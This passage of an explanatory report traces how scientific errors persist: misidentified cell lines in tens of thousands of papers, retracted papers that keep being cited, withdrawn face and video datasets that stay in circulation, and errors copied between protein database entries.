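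None of the misidentified lines that laboratories sent to Ralston and Haskayne's company were in ICLAC's register, so rules that rely on looking up a line's name can do little more for laboratories like these. People who pay for a test have probably already looked up the name or know the notorious lines, so most of the misidentified lines they still have can be found only by testing.

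## 2017 to 2026: counting the papers based on false cell lines

Registers and journal rules apply only to new manuscripts, and for a long time nobody knew how many published papers were based on false cell lines. Christopher Korch, the University of Colorado geneticist who later helped settle the MDA-MB-435 dispute, had counted them for two lines that are really HeLa. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Thousands of studies over 3 decades may have used contaminated or misidentified* (2016), researchers may have mistaken HeLa for HEp-2, supposedly a cancer of the larynx, in nearly 5,800 articles, and for Intestine 407, supposedly normal intestine, in another 1,336. In 2017 Serge Horbach and Willem Halffman of Radboud University in the Netherlands published a count covering hundreds of lines.

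### The 2017 count

Horbach and Halffman started from the December 2016 version of ICLAC's register and took only the 451 lines with no known authentic stock. If genuine cells of a line survive, a paper might have used them, but this was very unlikely for these lines.

Finding the papers was harder than they expected, because authors often name their cell lines only in the methods section, which the large indexes do not cover. They ran two searches of Web of Science, a citation database. For the first, they identified the founding papers of 255 lines and collected every paper that cited one, assuming that people mostly cite such a paper because they used the cells. For the second, they searched titles, abstracts and keywords for the names of the lines together with "cell" or "cell line", in the 25 research fields where the first search had found the most papers.

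On 4 August 2017 the searches returned 32,755 papers in total. Of these, 57 percent had appeared since 2000, and the yearly number was still growing. Authors in the United States contributed 36 percent. Japan had the most affected papers relative to all its papers on cells of any large contributor. China's share of the total had risen sharply over the previous five years, but the high failure rates in Chinese testing had been a misleading guide to where most of the affected papers came from.

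The second search at first returned many irrelevant papers because some cell lines have names that are also English words, such as WISH (Hayflick's amnion line) and OF. Horbach and Halffman read random samples of 100 papers to identify the problem names. They then required the word "cell" directly after 26 of the names and dropped another 15 from the search. They drew more samples, which each of them checked independently, and found that 6.5 percent of the papers did not belong in the count. They put the maximum at 10 percent. At 6.5 percent, about 2,100 of the 32,755 papers are false positives, which leaves about 30,600.

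The count probably misses more papers than it wrongly includes. The second search used only the register's spelling of each name, so it could miss a paper on "Int407" when the register had "Intestine 407". It also missed papers that name the line only in the methods section, unless they cited its founding paper. Souren and colleagues say that in their experience cell line names rarely appear in the searchable fields, and they call the 32,755 papers the tip of the iceberg. A later count by Korch and Amanda Capes-Davis found 9,894 papers that used HEp-2 or Intestine 407. That equals 30 percent of the 2017 total for all 451 lines, which suggests that the 2017 total is a considerable undercount.

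Still, the search results are no use as a blacklist. About one paper in 15 is wrongly included, and the results do not show which. Some of these papers use a line from the register but describe it correctly, for example by saying that KB cells are HeLa. Even a correctly included paper may have reached a sound conclusion. Horbach and Halffman told Retraction Watch's *Estimate* (2017) that their data were not precise enough to identify papers automatically or to accuse individual researchers.

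They also compared the total with the 4.5 to 5 million papers on cells, which gave a little under 0.8 percent. In the interview they called this comparison group the literature on cell lines, but it includes every paper in the same 25 fields with a word beginning "cell" in its title, abstract or keywords, and many of those papers presumably used no cell line. The 16 percent that Babic and colleagues reported for papers that do name cell lines is not directly comparable, because they used a longer list of problem lines and looser matching. But the risk that a paper about a cell line is based on a false one is probably well above 0.8 percent.

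### Half a million citations

Horbach and Halffman estimated that the 32,755 papers had received over 500,000 citations, not counting self-citations. Over 92 percent of the papers had at least one citation, and 46 had more than a thousand each.

The study's abstract describes these citations as half a million citing papers, but a paper that cites three of the 32,755 adds three citations. BioTechniques' *Contaminated cells contaminated literature* reports that Horbach suspects more than 500,000 papers "rely on" misidentified lines, which is probably a garbled version of the citation estimate. Over 40,000 papers published in 2016 cited at least one of the 32,755, which is a clearer measure of the secondary contaminated literature. Some of them were in psychiatry, engineering and agricultural science, where a reader is unlikely to recognise the name of a false cell line.

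The average is about 15 citations per paper. Weiskirchen applies this average to L-02, a supposed liver line that about 2,195 studies have used, and gets roughly 33,000 citations. That figure is only a rough illustration, as Weiskirchen acknowledges, because the rate varies a great deal between lines. The lines that Horbach and Halffman traced individually had between 30 and 52 citing papers for each original paper.

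### What happened after a line was exposed

Many of the 32,755 papers came out before anyone had shown that the line was false, so they are not evidence of carelessness. To see what researchers did after a line was shown to be false, Horbach and Halffman picked three cases at random from the register and followed the papers. The cases were ALVA-31, the prostate cancer line that is really PC-3; a family of four lines announced in 1994 as cells of the thymus, the gland where some immune cells mature; and JCA-1, established in 1990.

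| | ALVA-31 | Four thymic lines | JCA-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed source | Prostate cancer | Thymus | Prostate cancer |
| Actual source | Another prostate cancer | Liver cancer | Bladder cancer |
| Papers found | 56 | 69 | 64 |
| Papers citing those | 2,615 | 2,092 | 3,352 |
| Published after exposure | 22 | 43 | 18 |
| Mention the error | 2 of 22 | 0 of 13 checked | 3 of 18 |

For the thymic lines, Horbach and Halffman checked the 15 most recent papers. Thirteen had used the cells as thymic cells, and the other two cited the 1994 paper for its method. Altogether, only five of 53 papers (9 percent) mentioned the misidentification.

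The thymic error is more serious than the ALVA-31 one because liver cancer cells are a poor model of the thymus. Researchers seem to have eventually abandoned JCA-1. The last paper to use it dates from 2009, eight years after it was shown to be misidentified, whereas papers on ALVA-31 were still appearing after 15 years. Three cases are too few to show how common each pattern is, but Horbach and Halffman did not choose them because they were notorious.

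A larger study of a single line, KB, found almost the same proportion. By 2000, biologists had known for decades that KB, which dates from 1955 and was supposedly a mouth cancer, is HeLa. In *Widespread use of misidentified cell line KB (HeLa)*, Vaughan, Glänzel and colleagues (2017) found 631 articles from 2000 to 2014 that gave an origin for KB. Of these, 574 gave the false origin and only 57 (9 percent) gave the correct one.

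The French researcher Philippe Gorphe did something similar for HEp-2 in 2019. Souren and colleagues report that he found 1,036 articles published between 1954 and January 2018 that explicitly gave the line a laryngeal origin, and that the number had increased over three decades. The Chinese Wikipedia article *HEp 2* gives the peak as 93 articles in 2014, almost half a century after Gartler exposed the line.

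### More papers, but perhaps a smaller share

The rising numbers are consistent with the RRID study, in which the share of problematic lines may have fallen from 2013 onwards. The literature as a whole was growing, so the number of affected papers could rise even as the share fell. Suppose the number of papers using cell lines grows by 5 percent a year. After five years it is 28 percent higher, so the share of papers with false lines would have to fall by 22 percent to keep the number of affected papers level. If the share falls by only 10 percent, there will be about 15 percent more affected papers.

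Babic and colleagues themselves cite the 2017 count as evidence that the overall rate has not fallen, but Horbach and Halffman's yearly figures are numbers of papers, not rates. The two studies overlap for only about four years of the possible decline, and they searched different parts of the papers for different lists of lines. The 2017 count therefore does not show whether the share fell, and the evidence that it did was already weak.

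*Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* reports a search of Web of Science in January 2024 for eight cell lines that supposedly came from cancers of the upper throat but contain HeLa. Papers that used them, and citations of those papers, had continued to increase after the announcement that the lines were contaminated. The same caution applies to this count, because research on the disease may also have grown. The share of papers that use false lines is the better measure of whether researchers are becoming more careful, but the number of papers determines how much there is to correct.

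### What the research cost

Souren and colleagues report an estimate by Korch and Capes-Davis that researchers spent roughly $990 million on the 9,894 papers that used HEp-2 or Intestine 407. This is about $100,000 a paper, so the estimate apparently assumes that every paper cost the same, regardless of the size of the project.

The true rate could be several times higher or lower. Weiskirchen cites Stern and colleagues, who calculated that retracted papers funded by the NIH accounted for a mean of $392,582 each. At that rate, the 9,894 papers would have cost $3.9 billion. But the standard deviation was $423,256, more than the mean, so a few very expensive projects probably raised the average, and many of the HEp-2 papers must have cost less.

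The $990 million is the total cost of the research, only part of which was wasted. Gorphe's figures allow a rough estimate of that part. According to Wikipedia, he found 5,469 papers in MEDLINE that cited HEp-2, of which 1,036 (19 percent) called it laryngeal. Many of the others may have needed only human cells, for instance to grow a virus. If the same 19 percent applies to the 8,497 HEp-2 papers in the cost estimate, about 1,600 of them depended on the false origin, at a cost of $160 million. This estimate may be too low, since a paper can rely on the supposed origin without stating it where a database search would find it. Korch and Schweppe (2023), in *Institutional Best Laboratory Practices for Cell Line and Tissue Sample Authentication*, describe all 8,497 papers as using the line under its false identity. That is hard to reconcile with Gorphe's count unless they include any paper that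 writes "HEp-2" without mentioning HeLa.

Souren and colleagues think all false cell lines together have probably cost billions of dollars. If each of the 32,755 papers in the 2017 count cost $100,000, the total would be $3.3 billion, so their figure is plausible as an estimate of spending.

Korch and Schweppe cite a much larger figure, $28 billion a year, as an upper estimate of spending on irreproducible biomedical research from all causes. The main text of Weiskirchen's review also applies it to irreproducible research in general, but the abstract links the whole sum to faulty cell stocks. Korch and Schweppe also mistakenly write that HEp-2 was supposed to be a liver line and that the 32,755 papers used 251 false lines. In the 2017 study, 251 is the number of lines whose papers were still being cited that year, according to the first search. These mistakes are small, but they occur in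 publications by specialists in misidentification, and other people will copy the numbers.

### The argument over labelling old papers

In a 2015 poll, most readers of Retraction Watch, a website about retractions, thought journals should correct or retract papers that report data from misidentified lines. These readers probably favor retractions more than most scientists do, and there are several arguments for leaving the old papers unchanged.

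Many results don't depend on where the cells came from, as Gartler pointed out in 1968. For example, *Crocetin protected human hepatocyte LO2 cell from TGF-β-induced oxygen stress* tested crocetin, a compound found in saffron, on LO2 cells (another spelling of L-02, which is really HeLa) and concluded that it might help treat liver disease. A commentary on the paper accepts that crocetin affects cell survival and autophagy, the process by which cells digest their own components, because other research supports this. But it finds nothing in the study's data to support the conclusion about liver disease.

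This is a good reason not to retract every such paper, but the papers still need labels, because readers can only separate the sound part from the unsound part if they know what the cells were. Horbach and Halffman told Retraction Watch that some researchers had replied to them along the lines of "it makes no difference for my conclusions". The pair answered that in that case there was no reason to resist a warning label. *Nasopharyngeal Carcinoma Cell Lines* adds that readers use the description of a line to choose cells for their own work. A virologist's paper may reach correct conclusions and still persuade a cancer researcher that KB is a mouth cancer line.

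Only 9 percent of the later papers on KB, ALVA-31 and the other traced lines mentioned the error. This is evidence against the argument that the old papers will gradually drop out of use because specialists already know which lines are false. Some authors may have known and not said so, but then their readers still did not find out. Old papers on cell lines also stay in use for a long time. Horbach and Halffman found that founding papers from before 1980 had kept collecting citations for over 40 years on average.

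The possible harm to honest authors is a more serious concern, and Horbach and Halffman share it. Almost all of these papers result from honest error, yet some researchers have more than a hundred of them. According to Weiskirchen, a retraction can lead to lost credibility, an institutional investigation, trouble with funding and later papers, and possibly legal action if the results affected a clinical trial. Mass retraction would therefore punish people for trusting the label on a vial. It would also give anyone who discovers a mix-up in their own freezer a strong reason not to report it.

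Horbach and Halffman instead propose a neutral notice stating that the cell line in the study "is known to be misidentified and is actually Y" and referring readers to the evidence. The notice could describe the effect on the conclusions if it is clear and undisputed. Otherwise, readers would judge the effect themselves. They would keep retraction for papers whose seriously false conclusions could have a major impact on later research.

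The wording seems fair to authors because it describes the cells and accuses nobody. The format is more doubtful. Horbach and Halffman want journals to publish the notice as an expression of concern, and the definition they quote reserves that format for cases "when the full story is not yet clear". A paper's conclusions may fit that definition, but the identity of the cells in a line like KB has been clear for decades. Some readers also associate expressions of concern with suspected fraud, so an ordinary correction might do less damage to an author's reputation.

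To label the papers, someone would have to open each one and confirm that it used the false line. If each check took 15 minutes, 32,755 papers would take about 8,200 hours, or between four and five years of one person's time. That is not much for publishing as a whole, but the work would be spread across many journals. The nearly 5,800 HEp-2 articles in Korch's early count came from 1,182 journals, an average of about five each, so most journals would have few papers to check and little reason to start.

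Horbach and Halffman also suggest linking cell line databases to journal articles, so that each journal would not have to organise its own search. A reader who opened a paper on KB would then see the Cellosaurus warning beside it. Souren and colleagues supported the idea in 2022 and called on publishers to act. Authors could help by naming their cell lines in the abstract or keywords, where a search can find them.

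### How many papers journals have corrected

According to a column that Genetic Literacy Project reposted in 2016, the vast majority of journals had not put any disclaimer on the affected studies. In 2023, Korch and Schweppe could find only about 100 articles that journals had retracted, corrected or marked with a notice of concern because of false cell lines. This seems to be the latest count available, and it is about one for every 330 papers in the 2017 total. The real number may be somewhat higher, because a correction is easy to miss if its title does not mention cells, but it would have to be many times higher to cover more than a small fraction of the affected papers.

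Some authors do retract their papers when they find the problem themselves. In 2013 Ivan Radovanovic's group withdrew a paper from *Nature Methods* because the kidney line HEK-293 had contaminated its cultures, which according to Weiskirchen invalidated three years of work. Korch and Schweppe consider retraction impractical for most of the affected literature because of the cost and the damage to reputations. They cite a study by Stern and colleagues, whose estimate they summarise as $300,000 to $400,000 per retraction. But most of that sum is the money originally spent on the research, which leaving the paper in print does not recover.

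Souren and colleagues describe publishing errata as time-consuming, even for the *International Journal of Cancer*, which has trained staff. A journal without such staff would first have to discover that it had published papers based on false cell lines.

### Cell lines that may never have existed

Some recent cancer papers could not carry Horbach and Halffman's notice, because nobody knows which cells they used, if any. Jennifer Byrne's team at the University of Sydney studies errors in the short DNA and RNA sequences that researchers use to detect genes or switch them off. In Retraction Watch's *Misspelled cell lines take on new lives*, the team recalls deciding during an undergraduate project to also check the cell lines in a small group of papers about the human gene miR-145.

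*Misspellings or "miscellings"* (2024), by Danielle Oste, Byrne and others, reports that of 36 recent papers, 56 percent misidentified a sequence and 17 percent misidentified a cell line. Five of the names in these papers matched no indexed human cell line, and the team found 18 more such names elsewhere. It then examined 420 papers that mentioned at least one of eight of these untraceable names. In 235 of them (56 percent), the authors treated the name as a separate cell line. In the others, it may have been just a misspelling.

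Richardson explains in *Non-verifiable cell lines* how such a name could arise. BGC-823 and MGC-803 are two supposed stomach cancer lines that are themselves misidentified, since the first is HeLa and the second is a hybrid containing HeLa. Mixing up their names gives "BGC-803" and "MGC-823". Such a slip would be harmless if everyone could see which line the author meant. However, a typing error cannot explain a 2021 article in the *Journal of Gene Medicine* that reports separate experimental results for "BGC-803", "BSG-823", BGC-823 and MGC-803.

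The seven names that papers treated as separate cell lines are missing from the databases and lack other traces that real lines usually leave. Oste and colleagues found no publication describing how they were established. Authors said they had obtained six of the lines from repositories with public online catalogues, but the catalogues did not list them. Some papers also said that STR profiles existed for three of the lines, but the team could find none. A real line can be missing from the databases, especially if it is new or little used, and one missing record might be an oversight, but so many together make it doubtful that these lines exist as described.

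Richardson, who worked on the study, thinks the names probably began as typing errors and spread because paper mills did not check their facts. This would explain why wrong names and wrong sequences turn up together. A firm that invents its results runs no experiments, so it would miss a wrong sequence that a laboratory might notice when an experiment failed. The evidence is circumstantial, though. A real laboratory could have mislabelled a flask or copied a name from an earlier paper, and Richardson accepts that the lines might exist. The published study calls for further investigation of what they are.

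The team takes a firmer position in a conference poster by Oste, Pathmendra and colleagues, *Non-verifiable cell lines in cancer research papers describing human gene research*, which recommends retracting original papers that describe experiments with these lines and correcting reviews that mention them. Retraction is much harsher than a neutral notice, and it would be unfair to a laboratory that used real cells under a wrong name. Journals could first ask the authors for the cells. Anyone who did the experiments may still have a frozen vial, and an STR profile would show whose cells are in it.

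## Retracted papers and withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Journals have retracted too few papers on false cell lines to show how well retraction works, but they have retracted many other papers. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, counted 62,735 papers retracted by 30 October 2026. Retraction is the strongest correction a journal can make. The paper usually stays online, but the journal declares that nobody should rely on it.

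### From the journal's notice to the reader

The journal publishes a retraction notice and is supposed to label the paper's web page and PDF. Its publisher updates the paper's record at Crossref, which registers permanent codes (DOIs) for papers. PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, adds its own label. Other indexes, such as Scopus, Web of Science and the free OpenAlex, import some of these records. Researchers then copy references from the indexes into a reference manager such as EndNote or Zotero, which stores them and formats the bibliography. Labels can't be added to the PDFs that many people saved years earlier.

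Some retractions go unmarked at every step. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found a clear label on about 82 percent of publishers' official versions, and warned that copies in university archives may not have one. Indexes also disagree about which papers have been retracted. *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing* compared Crossref, Scopus, Web of Science and the Retraction Watch database. Together they listed 49,924 publications as retracted, but all four agreed on only 1,593 (3 percent). That percentage understates their agreement, because an index cannot label a paper it doesn't include. A fairer figure is the 10,512 publications (21 percent) whose status was in dispute. *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* (Salami, McCumber and Schneider, 2024) dates that level of disagreement to April 2023.

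A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes how a correct retraction label can fail to reach the user. The reader downloaded the references of 47 retracted papers from Web of Science in one batch. The publisher had labelled every paper clearly, but in the batch file the word "retracted" appeared only in the article-type field, and EndNote's alert did not go off. This is one person's experience, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

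### The Matsuyama trial

In December 2005 the journal *Chest* published a randomised trial by Wataru Matsuyama and colleagues in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They reported that a diet rich in omega-3 fats reduced inflammation and helped patients exercise. In October 2008 the journal retracted the paper because Matsuyama's university had found that Matsuyama, who had died by then, had falsified data.

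By the end of 2019, 148 publications had cited the trial, 116 of them after the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, cite a case study that examined 112 of these 116 and found that only five mentioned the retraction, three of them by the same group of researchers. Another 44 described the trial's methods or results without a warning. Web of Science lists seven citations from the two years before the retraction and 14 from the two years after. The retraction notice evidently did not stop the citations, though they might well have been rising anyway because the paper was still new.

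Readers had little chance of noticing the retraction. In early 2020, none of the full-text versions online was labelled as retracted. A search for the trial's title on 12 platforms listed the retraction notice above the paper on only four. On ScienceDirect, the notice was result 82 of 194, and Google Scholar did not return it at all. Five of the eight databases with a record of the paper used a word like "retracted", but only one linked to the notice. Some links to the notice were broken because of small mistakes in the records, such as page 892 instead of 893.

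Hsiao and Schneider also mention 23 publications that relied on the falsified result without citing the trial, citing instead a work that had described it. Eighteen of them cited the same 2012 review article, which called omega-3 supplements "particularly beneficial" in COPD. Another of the 23 was an Irish nutrition shop's advice to athletes. The true number is probably higher, since the search covered only the most recent citing works. A label on the original paper would not have helped these readers, who had no reason to look it up. No other trial had studied the same question, so the claim had no sound evidence behind it.

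### How often citing papers mention a retraction

Hsiao and Schneider found much the same in a far larger study, which suggests that the trial was not an unusually bad case. They searched more than two million open-access articles for citations of the 7,813 papers that PubMed listed as retracted in August 2020, and found 48,134 passages that cited one. Of these, 13,252 appeared after the calendar year of the retraction, so most authors had time to see the notice before they submitted their own work.

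They then looked for signs that the citing authors knew about the retraction. They searched each passage, and the five sentences on either side, for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn", and read every match to exclude phrases like "withdrawal symptoms". They also counted papers that cited the retraction notice. If a paper acknowledged the retraction once, all its passages about the retracted work counted as acknowledging it. Even so, only 722 passages, or 5.4 percent, counted.

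A word search misses an author who calls a paper "discredited", so the true share of citations that acknowledge a retraction may be somewhat higher. Some of the other citations are probably harmless mentions in a list of background reading. But authors cited the papers in much the same places in their articles before and after the retraction, which suggests that most kept using them as before. The move from print to the web had not obviously helped. Hsiao and Schneider cite an early study of 82 retracted papers in which five of 178 later citations (3 percent) acknowledged the retraction.

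Citations acknowledge famous retractions much more often. The best known is that of Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which the journal partly retracted in 2004 and fully in 2010. Of the papers citing it from 2005 to 2010, 38 percent acknowledged the retraction, and 72 percent did from 2011 to 2018. For two retracted Covid-19 papers, 48 percent of citations did. People had heard about these retractions on the news, so they did not need a label in a database to learn of them.

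### Counts from 2025 and 2026

The number of articles that cite retracted work has grown quickly. In *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, Cabanac and Weber-Boer searched 12 million articles for references to work that journals had already retracted. They found 674 articles with such a reference in 2005 and 13,927 in 2024, a rise from about 0.18 to 1.4 percent of all articles published in each year.

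The eightfold increase came from more retracted papers being available to cite, not from heavier use of each one, so it does not mean that authors have become eight times as careless. The 2005 articles cited 638 different retracted papers 688 times, and the 2024 articles cited 14,214 such papers 15,339 times. In both years, each cited retracted paper received an average of 1.08 references.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, started instead from a random sample of 397 retracted papers and found that 212 (53 percent) had been cited a year or more after retraction. The median paper had one such citation, while a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. Most retracted papers therefore do little harm individually, and a few account for much of the problem. By 2026 the OpenAlex index labelled 392 of the 397 as retracted, but some labels may be newer than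 the citations, and an author who never opens OpenAlex doesn't see them.

Other counts are higher. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* found that 462 of 515 retracted papers (90 percent) were cited after retraction. The share depends heavily on how long after retraction a citation must appear to count, so percentages from different studies are hard to compare.

Encyclopaedias also continue to cite retracted papers. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) examined 1,181 citations of retracted papers and classed 845 as problematic. In 237 cases, an editor had added the paper after its retraction without a warning, which a check at the time could have prevented. The other 608 problematic citations were added before the retraction. Those editors had done nothing wrong, and the citations can only be corrected if someone returns to them later.

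### Does a retraction reduce citations?

Papers that go on collecting citations might have collected many more without the retraction, so the useful comparison is with similar papers that nobody retracted. Mohasel Arjomandi matched 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with others from the same journal and year. Before the retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as their matches. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after the retraction and 0.47 in the year after that. If it would otherwise have stayed at 1.3, retraction had cut citations by

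$$1 - \frac{0.47}{1.3} \approx 64\%$$

by the second year. This is a large effect, but it still left about two citations per paper in that year. The estimate also assumes that the retracted papers would have kept their lead, and some of them may have been about to fade anyway.

*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) found that the most cited retracted papers lost the most citations, both in number and relative to the papers they were matched with. They also received more attention when they were retracted, which fits the Wakefield case.

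By contrast, in a preprint that Retraction Watch covered in 2026, Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland found that citations rose, peaked and declined in much the same way whether or not a paper had a retraction or other notice. They followed 172 papers on clinical trials by one nutrition researcher, Zatollah Asemi, and had reported problems with all of them to the journals in 2019. The journals had since retracted 23, published expressions of concern about 38 and attached some other notice to 41, leaving 70 unmarked.

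The two results conflict less than they seem to. Only 23 of the Asemi papers were retracted, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect. The notices came an average of five years after publication, around when citations peaked anyway. The comparison papers were also by Asemi, and readers who had heard about the case might have stopped citing them too. The four researchers argue that their finding applies more widely because the trials appeared in 65 journals. Jodi Schneider, who co-wrote the study of citing passages, was less convinced. The larger study is the better guide to the effect of an average retraction, but the Asemi case is a good example of the effect of a late one.

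### A shared list, a standard and a quarter of a million emails

Retraction Watch's journalists built their database because no index had a complete list of retractions. Crossref acquired it in 2023, which made it more useful and accessible, according to *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex* (2024). Anyone can now download it, including the makers of indexes and reference managers. Zotero was already using it to warn people about retracted papers in their libraries.

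The database also gives coded reasons for each retraction, and it may sometimes be the only public record. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) notes that the computing society ACM moves removed articles to a "dark archive", where readers may be unable to find them.

Mohasel Arjomandi found 3,205 papers that PubMed labels as retracted but the database lacks, three quarters of them with notices from 2024 or later. PubMed also had no retraction label for about 11 percent of the papers that both cover. An alert that uses both sources would miss fewer retractions than one that uses either alone.

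A shared list still depends on publishers to announce their retractions clearly. Schneider, Woods and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing the Inadvertent Spread of Retracted Science*, identified inconsistent records and poorly visible labels as part of the problem. In 2024 NISO, a US standards body for libraries and publishers, issued a recommended practice for communicating retractions and expressions of concern. Publishers are free to ignore it, and nobody seems to have measured its effect yet, but it addresses a real gap. In a reply to comments at Retraction Watch, the team behind the Asemi preprint complained that two publishers had put notes on the web pages of many of these trials, but the indexes had not picked them up.

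The best test of any remedy is a randomised trial by DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre, reported in *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article*. They divided nearly 16,000 retracted papers into two groups. Their software, RetractoBot, sent 246,749 emails in January and February 2024 to authors who had cited papers in one of the groups. The team then counted new citations for a year, starting in May to allow for articles already in press. The mean citation rate did not differ significantly between the groups (a difference of −0.007, with a 95 percent interval from −0.055 to 0.041).

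Of the 15,667 authors who answered a survey question, 81 percent had not known about any of the retractions in their email. Only about 6 percent of the emails produced an answer, but the 81 percent figure is consistent with how rarely papers acknowledge that a work they cite has been retracted. The emails probably failed to reduce citations because they went to people who had already cited a paper and might never need it again, not to those who would cite it next. DeVito and colleagues suggest another possibility, that alerts in reference managers were already reducing citations in both groups.

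Checking the reference list before publication would reach the next author who cites a retracted paper. Cabanac and Weber-Boer recommend this check. Four publishers (Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and Frontiers) own the journals behind more than half of the affected articles. Software can do most of the checking by comparing DOIs with the database, and an editor would then ask the author to remove the reference or mention the retraction. Nobody has yet tested this the way RetractoBot was tested, but it doesn't depend on the author noticing anything.

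Such a match should not count as evidence against the author. Among the biomedical papers that Mohasel Arjomandi followed from February 2024, journals later retracted 0.27 percent of those with one retracted reference and 0.035 percent of those with none. Within the same journal and year, citing retracted work was still associated with about three times the odds of retraction. But more than 99 percent of the papers with one retracted reference were not retracted, and 84 percent of the papers that were later retracted had no retracted references.

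### Datasets that outlive their withdrawal

Retracted papers have also become training data. peS2o is a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. Gracia searched it for 38,422 retracted papers and estimated that it contains about 12,200 of them. For 79 percent of a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. An AI model did the checking, which is a weakness, but one would expect this result if the collectors copied the papers without their retraction notices. Chatbots can repeat such papers too, and Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues advise users to check the sources themselves (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026).

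Two well-known datasets were withdrawn from their official sites in 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of face photographs from the web, and DukeMTMC was video of people walking around Duke University's campus. The objections were mainly about privacy and surveillance, and the datasets were withdrawn to stop people from using them. These withdrawals differed from most retractions because the images were not false, and results based on them may be accurate.

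Withdrawing the datasets MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC did not end their use. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) summarises their finding that, months after the withdrawal, both withdrawn datasets were still available on file-sharing sites and inside other datasets, and published papers had used them hundreds of times. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) had already reported that people were downloading MS-Celeb-1M from Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research data.

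Derived datasets, which add to or change the original images and are published under a new name, are harder to deal with than plain copies. In Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, Narayanan counts at least 20 that incorporate Labeled Faces in the Wild. During the pandemic, developers added masks to the faces in withdrawn datasets to improve face recognition, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. As with a HeLa culture under another label, a user may not know what the new dataset contains, and a search for the old name may not find it.

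Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined over time. An earlier count found 21 projects on GitHub that still used the dataset after its withdrawal, and *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found four on 10 December 2022. But the second count could easily have missed some projects, because it relied on Google searches after GitHub's own search found none. It also would not have included private projects or models that companies had already trained.

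Deleting a dataset's download page also leaves no obvious place for a warning, whereas a retracted paper normally stays where it was, with a label. Someone who gets the files elsewhere may never hear of the withdrawal. Researchers who want to examine what was wrong with the dataset also lose access to it, which is why *Multimodal datasets* argues for a more restrictive licence instead of retraction. A licence would at least keep an official copy available with conditions attached, though it would not stop people from ignoring them.

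Some datasets can be repaired rather than withdrawn. An audit of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, judged 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive, and the ImageNet team planned to remove them. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) recommends removing the offensive categories from Tiny Images, another picture collection, but the creators of Tiny Images withdrew the whole dataset. A cleaned version gives users something to switch to, as the verified oesophageal lines did for laboratories that gave up SEG-1. Cleaning would not have solved the problem with DukeMTMC, because the objection was to the footage itself.

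Peng and colleagues conclude that responsibility for a dataset has to be shared throughout its life, instead of resting on one decision to take it down. One way to do this is to have an independent organisation look after datasets and control their use. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* supports the idea but doubts that anyone would fund it, because academic careers depend on publishing new results and maintenance earns little credit.

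## Wrong entries in gene and protein databases

Software labels new entries in gene and protein databases by automatically copying from existing ones. An error can therefore spread without a person reusing it, whereas an error in a retracted paper spreads only when someone cites or reuses the paper.

Sequencing a genome gives the order of the letters in an organism's DNA, and software can use this to work out the chain of amino acids in each protein. But finding out what the proteins do takes experiments, and there are far too many proteins to test. UniProt, the most widely used protein database, held about 246 million sequences in 2024 (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *UniProt*). Estimates of the share with any link to experimental data range from under 0.5 percent to 15 percent (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025, *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting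 enzymatic functions*).

Most of the other proteins get their labels, or annotations, by similarity. Software finds the closest relative that already has a label and copies its name and function to the new protein. This often works because many related proteins still do the same job. But when a gene is duplicated, one copy may evolve a new function while its sequence changes little. The relative's label may also have been copied from another protein, and it's possible that nobody has tested any protein in the chain.

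A spelling mistake makes the copying of descriptions between entries visible. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* found 99 protein entries with the description "Putaitve" instead of "putative". Sixty-two fall into eight families of similar proteins, as one would expect if software had copied the description between related proteins. The typo was harmless, but a wrong function spreads in the same way and is harder to spot because it looks like any other entry.

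### How copying multiplies a small error rate

In 2002 Walter Gilks and colleagues built a probabilistic model of how copying spreads errors through a database, a process they called the percolation of errors. They concluded that repeated copying steadily lowers a database's quality. Gilks and Audit later extended the model to databases with several levels.

A simpler model shows why the damage can be so large. Suppose that laboratories test a share $p$ of all new entries and get a fraction $\varepsilon$ of these wrong. Software copies each remaining label from a randomly chosen existing entry, and makes a fresh mistake with probability $\delta$. Nobody corrects anything. If a share $e$ of the existing entries is wrong, a copied label is right only when the source was right and the copying added no mistake. A new entry is therefore wrong with probability

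$$p\varepsilon + (1-p)\,[1-(1-e)(1-\delta)]$$

The database stops getting worse when this equals $e$, which gives a long-run error rate of

$$e = \frac{p\varepsilon + (1-p)\delta}{1-(1-p)(1-\delta)}$$

With $p$ = 5 percent, $\varepsilon$ = 2 percent and $\delta$ = 5 percent, this is $0.0485/0.0975$, so about half of all entries end up wrong even though no single step goes wrong more than 5 percent of the time. If we trace an entry back through the labels it came from, each step has a 5 percent chance of reaching a tested protein and nearly the same chance of reaching a copying mistake, so the two are about equally likely to come first.

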